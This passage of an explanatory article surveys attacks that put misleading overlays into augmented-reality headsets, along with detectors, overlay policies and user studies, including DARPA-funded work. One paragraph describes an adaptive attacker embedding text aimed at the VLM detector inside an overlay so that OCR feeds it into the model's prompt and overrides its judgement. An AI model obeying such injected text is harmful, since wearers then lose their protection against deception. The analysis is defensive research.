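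Twenty-six people also checked the dataset's labels, and their average agreement was 4.53 out of 5. This supports the labels but does not show that wearers would notice the attacks. The researchers had explained the attacks to the participants beforehand and showed them both versions of each scene, while a wearer sees only the combined view.

### How many alarms would be real

The 88.94% depends on AR-VIM's mix of cases, in which more than half the pairs contain an attack. In this test, 215 of VIM-Sense's 239 alarms (90%) were correct, but on a real headset nearly all overlays would be harmless.

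Suppose the detector catches 88.9% of manipulated views, correctly passes 88.9% of harmless ones, and meets one manipulated view in every 1,000. (The rates in the test were close to this, at 89.2% and 88.6%.) Out of 100,000 views, 100 would be manipulated and the detector would catch about 89 of them. It would also raise a false alarm on 11.1% of the other 99,900 views, or about 11,089 times. The share of real alarms would be

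89/(89 + 11,089) ≈ 0.8%.

More than 99 out of 100 warnings would therefore be wrong. The true rate of attacks is unknown and could well be lower than one in 1,000, in which case an even smaller share of warnings would be right. Everyday overlays might cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers designed many of the harmless cases to resemble attacks. But for half the warnings to be right at a rate of one in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 11.1% to about 0.09%.

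Rewording the prompt mainly trades one kind of error for another. The standard prompt describes the user as not easily fooled. When the researchers changed this to easily fooled, the VLM missed 13 attacks instead of 26, but its false alarms rose from 24 to 125 of the 211 harmless pairs.

### Ten metres before the warning

VIM-Sense took an average of 7.07 seconds to reach a verdict in a simulation that fed it the recorded videos. The researchers then ran it from an app on a Samsung phone, with a nearby workstation for the text recognition, and measured an average of 7.17 seconds over 30 trials. In that time, a wearer walking at 1.4 metres per second covers

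1.4 × 7.17 ≈ 10 metres.

If a false arrow appears 5 metres before a junction, the wearer is already 5 metres down the wrong corridor when the warning arrives. Timing in the phone test also began only when the user pressed a button to request a check, so the 7.17 seconds exclude the time a person needs to become suspicious.

Xiu and Gorlatova consider the delay acceptable for indoor navigation, assembly training and visual search, but possibly too long for driving. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 100 metres in 7.17 seconds. Their judgement about indoor navigation is doubtful unless the headset hides each new arrow until the check finishes and the wearer is willing to wait. Someone assembling a cupboard could tolerate the delay more easily.

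The Duke group's previous detector, *ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025), was much faster but did a simpler task. One version was designed to find virtual content that covers an important real object. Another was designed to find content that changes an object's apparent meaning, such as a virtual plant that makes a smart speaker look like a flowerpot, which someone might then water.

The first version uses a VLM to identify the most important object in the camera picture, for example a stop sign. Other software then finds the object's outline in each frame and measures how much of the object the virtual content covers. If the content covers at least 25% of the object, the headset makes the content more transparent so that the wearer can see the object. The VLM has to process only a few frames, and comparing outlines only requires counting pixels. The outline method was 92.15% accurate,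 compared with 81.04% for asking GPT-4o directly whether the virtual content covered the object.

The second version needs a VLM every time to judge whether the virtual content lines up with the real object, looks realistic, and gives a false impression of what the object is or does. It raises an alarm only if the VLM judges that all three are true.

| System | What it looks for | Test pairs | Accuracy | Delay | Distance walked |
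|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViDDAR | A covered object | 306 | 92.15% | 0.53 s | 0.7 m |
| ViDDAR | A changed meaning | 114 | 82.46% | 9.62 s | 13.5 m |
| VIM-Sense | Replaced, hidden or added information | 452 | 88.94% | 7.17 s | 10 m |

These accuracies come from different datasets, so the table cannot show that VIM-Sense is better than the version of ViDDAR that judges meaning. The 114 pairs used to test that version covered only ten combinations of object and setting. The 92.15% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 25% threshold after looking at the test data.

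### What a comparison cannot reveal

VIM-Sense checks whether overlays conflict with the camera picture, which is assumed to be accurate. A forged paper exit sign appears in the picture both with and without overlays, so it creates no conflict. A false arrow pointing down an unmarked corridor also creates no conflict, because nothing in the real scene shows the right way. A navigation app could compare the arrow with its route, but a general detector has no information about the wearer's destination.

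The published tests don't include an attacker who adapts to the detector. Such an attacker could add text meant for the VLM to the overlay, and the text recognition would copy it into the prompt. Li and Chen saw something similar when injected text seemed to override the model meant to detect it. The filters that remove suspicious text from a scene before a VLM reads it could also help here, with the same risk of hiding something the wearer needs.

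A detector also needs access to both pictures, which the headset's maker may not grant to other companies' software. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, studied a detector that receives only the combined view, with no information about which app drew what. It checks for virtual items that contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the text "Restroom is on the right". The group recorded 312 videos with a Quest 3, half containing a contradiction, and used them to test 11 VLMs. The models understood the contradictions reasonably well, but the researchers saw room for improvement and found it hard to combine accuracy with speed.

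This method suits a headset where several apps draw at once and one is malicious. It would miss a lone false label. It would also miss a malicious library that controls everything its host app draws, because the library can make all the false items agree.

In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality*, Chen, Andreyev and colleagues (2025) combined a VLM with a particle filter to make the detector's verdicts easier to explain. A particle filter is a statistical method that keeps many competing hypotheses and reweights them as new evidence arrives. They report accuracy up to 10.7% better than strong existing methods on difficult attacks. When attacks are rare, however, even a more accurate detector can raise more false alarms than real ones.

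### Rules about where an overlay may appear

A headset can also apply rules that restrict overlays before it draws them, which avoids waiting for a VLM. *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) presented Arya, the founding design for this approach. At the time, Microsoft's HoloLens guidelines advised developers not to cover too much of the wearer's view, but the headset did not enforce this. The researchers wanted the system to enforce such limits because an app may be malicious or contain mistakes.

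Arya places a policy module between the apps and the display. Recognition software finds real objects such as cars and people, and the module compares their positions with those of the virtual objects. Each policy pairs a condition, such as a virtual object covering a real vehicle, with an action, such as making the virtual object partly transparent. The researchers based one policy on a guideline that roadside trees should not block road signs, and applied the same rule to virtual objects. Other policies can stop one app from covering another's warnings, or prevent virtual objects from suddenly appearing and startling the wearer.

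This kind of policy can control when and where an app displays something, but not what the app displays. Suppose an app draws the label "Hotel" in the empty sky above a hospital. The label does not cover a vehicle, person or sign, and it does not move suddenly. Arya would allow it, as it would allow the correct label in the same place, because the two differ only in meaning.

Stricter rules about position would not solve this. A ban on covering any sign would have stopped the false hospital sign in the Duke demonstration, but it would also stop a translation app from placing English text over an Italian sign. The rules also depend on someone's list of important objects, and importance varies with the situation. Xiu and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which matters on a road but not on a shelf in a sign shop. For that reason, they used a VLM to choose the important object.

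Arya's prototype enforced the policies in its test cases, and the researchers found the effect on performance acceptable. The tests used virtual scenes instead of real sensor data, so they do not show how well the policies would work if the recognition software missed a car. On a real headset, an attacker who deceived the camera or depth sensor could presumably make a policy fail in the same way.

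### Twenty-one people and a false green box

If neither rules nor detectors stop a false overlay, the wearer has to notice it. *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* reports a 2023 study by Cheng, Tian and colleagues of 21 people aged 20 to 28. Each sat at a computer wearing a Meta Quest 2 headset that showed them the real room through an added stereo camera. The researchers told them the study was about the effect of wearing a headset and did not mention attacks.

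In the first of three tasks, participants had to click a mouse as soon as a red box on the monitor turned green. The headset sometimes drew a virtual box over part of the view, partly transparent and slightly misaligned so that the real box stayed visible. The researchers counted a click as slow if it was more than two standard deviations outside the group's average without virtual content.

| Virtual box | Real box | Clicked too early | Slow among valid clicks |
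|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Red | Red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| Green | Green | – | 14 of 21 |
| Red | Green | – | 16 of 21 |

Nobody had clicked too early in the earlier round without virtual boxes. The false green box caused more early clicks than the red one, which suggests that people were responding to its colour and not just to a sudden movement. However, everyone faced the green-box attack first, so practice may account for part of the difference.

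After the attacks, some participants also became more cautious and took longer even when the view was accurate. In the levels of the same round that contained no virtual box, 33 of 84 clicks were slow, compared with 10 of 168 in the earlier round.

The second task was to memorise sequences of flashing buttons while the headset played sounds. Twelve people failed at the fourth level, compared with two in the round without sounds. The paper is inconsistent about whether the sound at that level was a ringtone or a notification. An earlier sound, during a shorter sequence, had little effect.

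In the third task, participants counted the red cards among virtual playing cards shown by the headset, while the monitor behind the cards displayed an instruction to raise a hand immediately. The message grew larger and its background began to flash, but 13 of the 21 people responded only after the cards had gone. Telling people to stay aware of their surroundings made no visible difference. Ten of the 16 who were told this responded that late, as did three of the five who were not.

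The study did not compare malicious content with harmless virtual content, so it cannot separate the effect of malicious content from ordinary distraction. A navigation arrow that needs close attention might hide an approaching cyclist just as well as the cards hid the message.

### How they explained it

Most participants noticed something odd but did not suspect an attack. Of the 20 with usable interviews, 14 at first thought the headset was malfunctioning, and some compared it with glitches in games. Others assumed that the boxes or sounds were there to help them. Seven initially mistook an artificial sound for a real one, and one wondered whose phone was ringing.

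Ten participants guessed that the effects might be a deliberate part of the study, and two worked out its full purpose. Even those two had performed worse during the attacks, so suspicion does not reliably protect a person who has to react within a second.

Attempts to adapt sometimes backfired. One participant noticed that the virtual green box appeared in time with the real one, so he decided to click whenever a virtual box appeared. A red virtual box then misled him. Two people tried to swat the false green box away. Cheng and colleagues suggest that headsets could recognise this gesture and offer to remove the object.

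### When people can check, and when they know it is virtual

A wearer who can compare a label with the real object should be harder to mislead. Anspach (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Manipulative Content on Human Performance in Augmented Reality* with a memory game where players turn over two cards at a time to find matching pairs. A HoloLens 2 displayed a label beside each card once the player turned it over, and the label stayed when the card was face down again. The analysis covers 16 of the 19 participants, each of whom played under all five conditions.

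| Labels | Average number of pairs turned over |
|---|---|
| Correct | 13.4 |
| None | 17.3 |
| Some correct, some false or irrelevant | 17.9 |
| Irrelevant facts about platypuses | 19.2 |
| False | 19.3 |

Players did significantly better with correct labels than in any other condition. The difference between false labels and no labels was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that false labels did more than remove the benefit of correct ones. With only 16 people, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The irrelevant facts slowed players down, with an average game taking 134 seconds, compared with 91 seconds without labels.

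Some players quickly recognised the false labels and ignored them. A few found them useful, because any label showed that they had already turned over that card. Others assumed the headset was giving them hints, even when the labels were clearly wrong. These players had just seen the real card, whereas someone following an arrow through an unfamiliar building has not seen the destination.

More realistic headsets make it harder to recognise that an object is virtual. For *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 experts to devise attacks that exploit this confusion. The experts' 36 scenarios fell into four kinds: a copy of a real object, a new virtual object, a disguise that makes one object look like another, and a change to an object's apparent qualities, such as a virtual stain on a product. The researchers built one attack of each kind on an Apple Vision Pro and tried them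 on 26 people during everyday tasks such as shopping and finding their way through a space.

The attacks changed people's behaviour 85–100% of the time, and the most successful ones were also the hardest to notice. None of the 26 participants attributed anything odd to an attacker. With a sample this small, an observed rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%.

Recognising a virtual object did not stop people from acting on it. Some participants knew that an overlay on a product was virtual but still used it to decide what to buy. When virtual obstacles blocked the way, 88% walked around them although they recognised that they were not physical. This is weaker evidence of deception than the shopping result, because a detour takes little effort and may just be habit, but an attacker could still use such obstacles to steer someone.

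These findings limit what a "virtual" label on each object could achieve. A label that names the source of an overlay might be more useful, because a wearer could distrust an unfamiliar app. Wang and colleagues recommend that headsets record the source of virtual content and restrict interactions with it. They also recommend educating users.

heise's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* suggests a "reality button" that hides all overlays at once. Cheng and colleagues propose something similar, as Roesner and colleagues had before them. People who blame a glitch or believe the overlay is helping them have little reason to press it. The button also has to show the real scene. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with 20 people in which researchers secretly replaced a headset's live camera view with a three-dimensional reconstruction, and nobody remarked on the change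 unprompted. A see-through headset such as the HoloLens 2 avoids this problem, because the wearer looks at the room through a transparent display.

The tasks in all of these studies required sight, so their results say little about a blind wearer who hears a false description.

### DARPA's interest in the wearer's mind

Soldiers who use headsets in combat face opponents with a strong motive to mislead them. The US defence research agency DARPA has given SRI, an American research institute, a multi-year, multimillion-dollar contract to study "cognitive attacks" on headset wearers and develop defences against them. The SRI team had previously designed a mixed-reality headset for the battlefield.

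The team plans to work in three phases. It will first analyse what wearers do, identify possible attacks and measure normal performance. It will then refine models of how attacks could reduce that performance, and finally develop and test countermeasures. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will always behave correctly, but a person may respond differently to the same signal each time. Jeffrey Lubin, who leads the project, therefore wants a model that predicts how likely each response is. SRI's announcement includes no results. DARPA also helped fund the Duke group through a separate award, and that work produced the measurements for VIM-Sense.

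DARPA specified five categories of attack. Some make the wearer sick or dizzy, some alter what the wearer perceives, and some distract with useless or misleading information. Others secretly monitor the wearer's reactions to learn about weaknesses. The fifth aims to destroy the wearer's confidence so that they stop using the headset. An opponent could attempt this by repeatedly setting off a detector that already gives mostly false alarms, and would not need to display any convincing false information.
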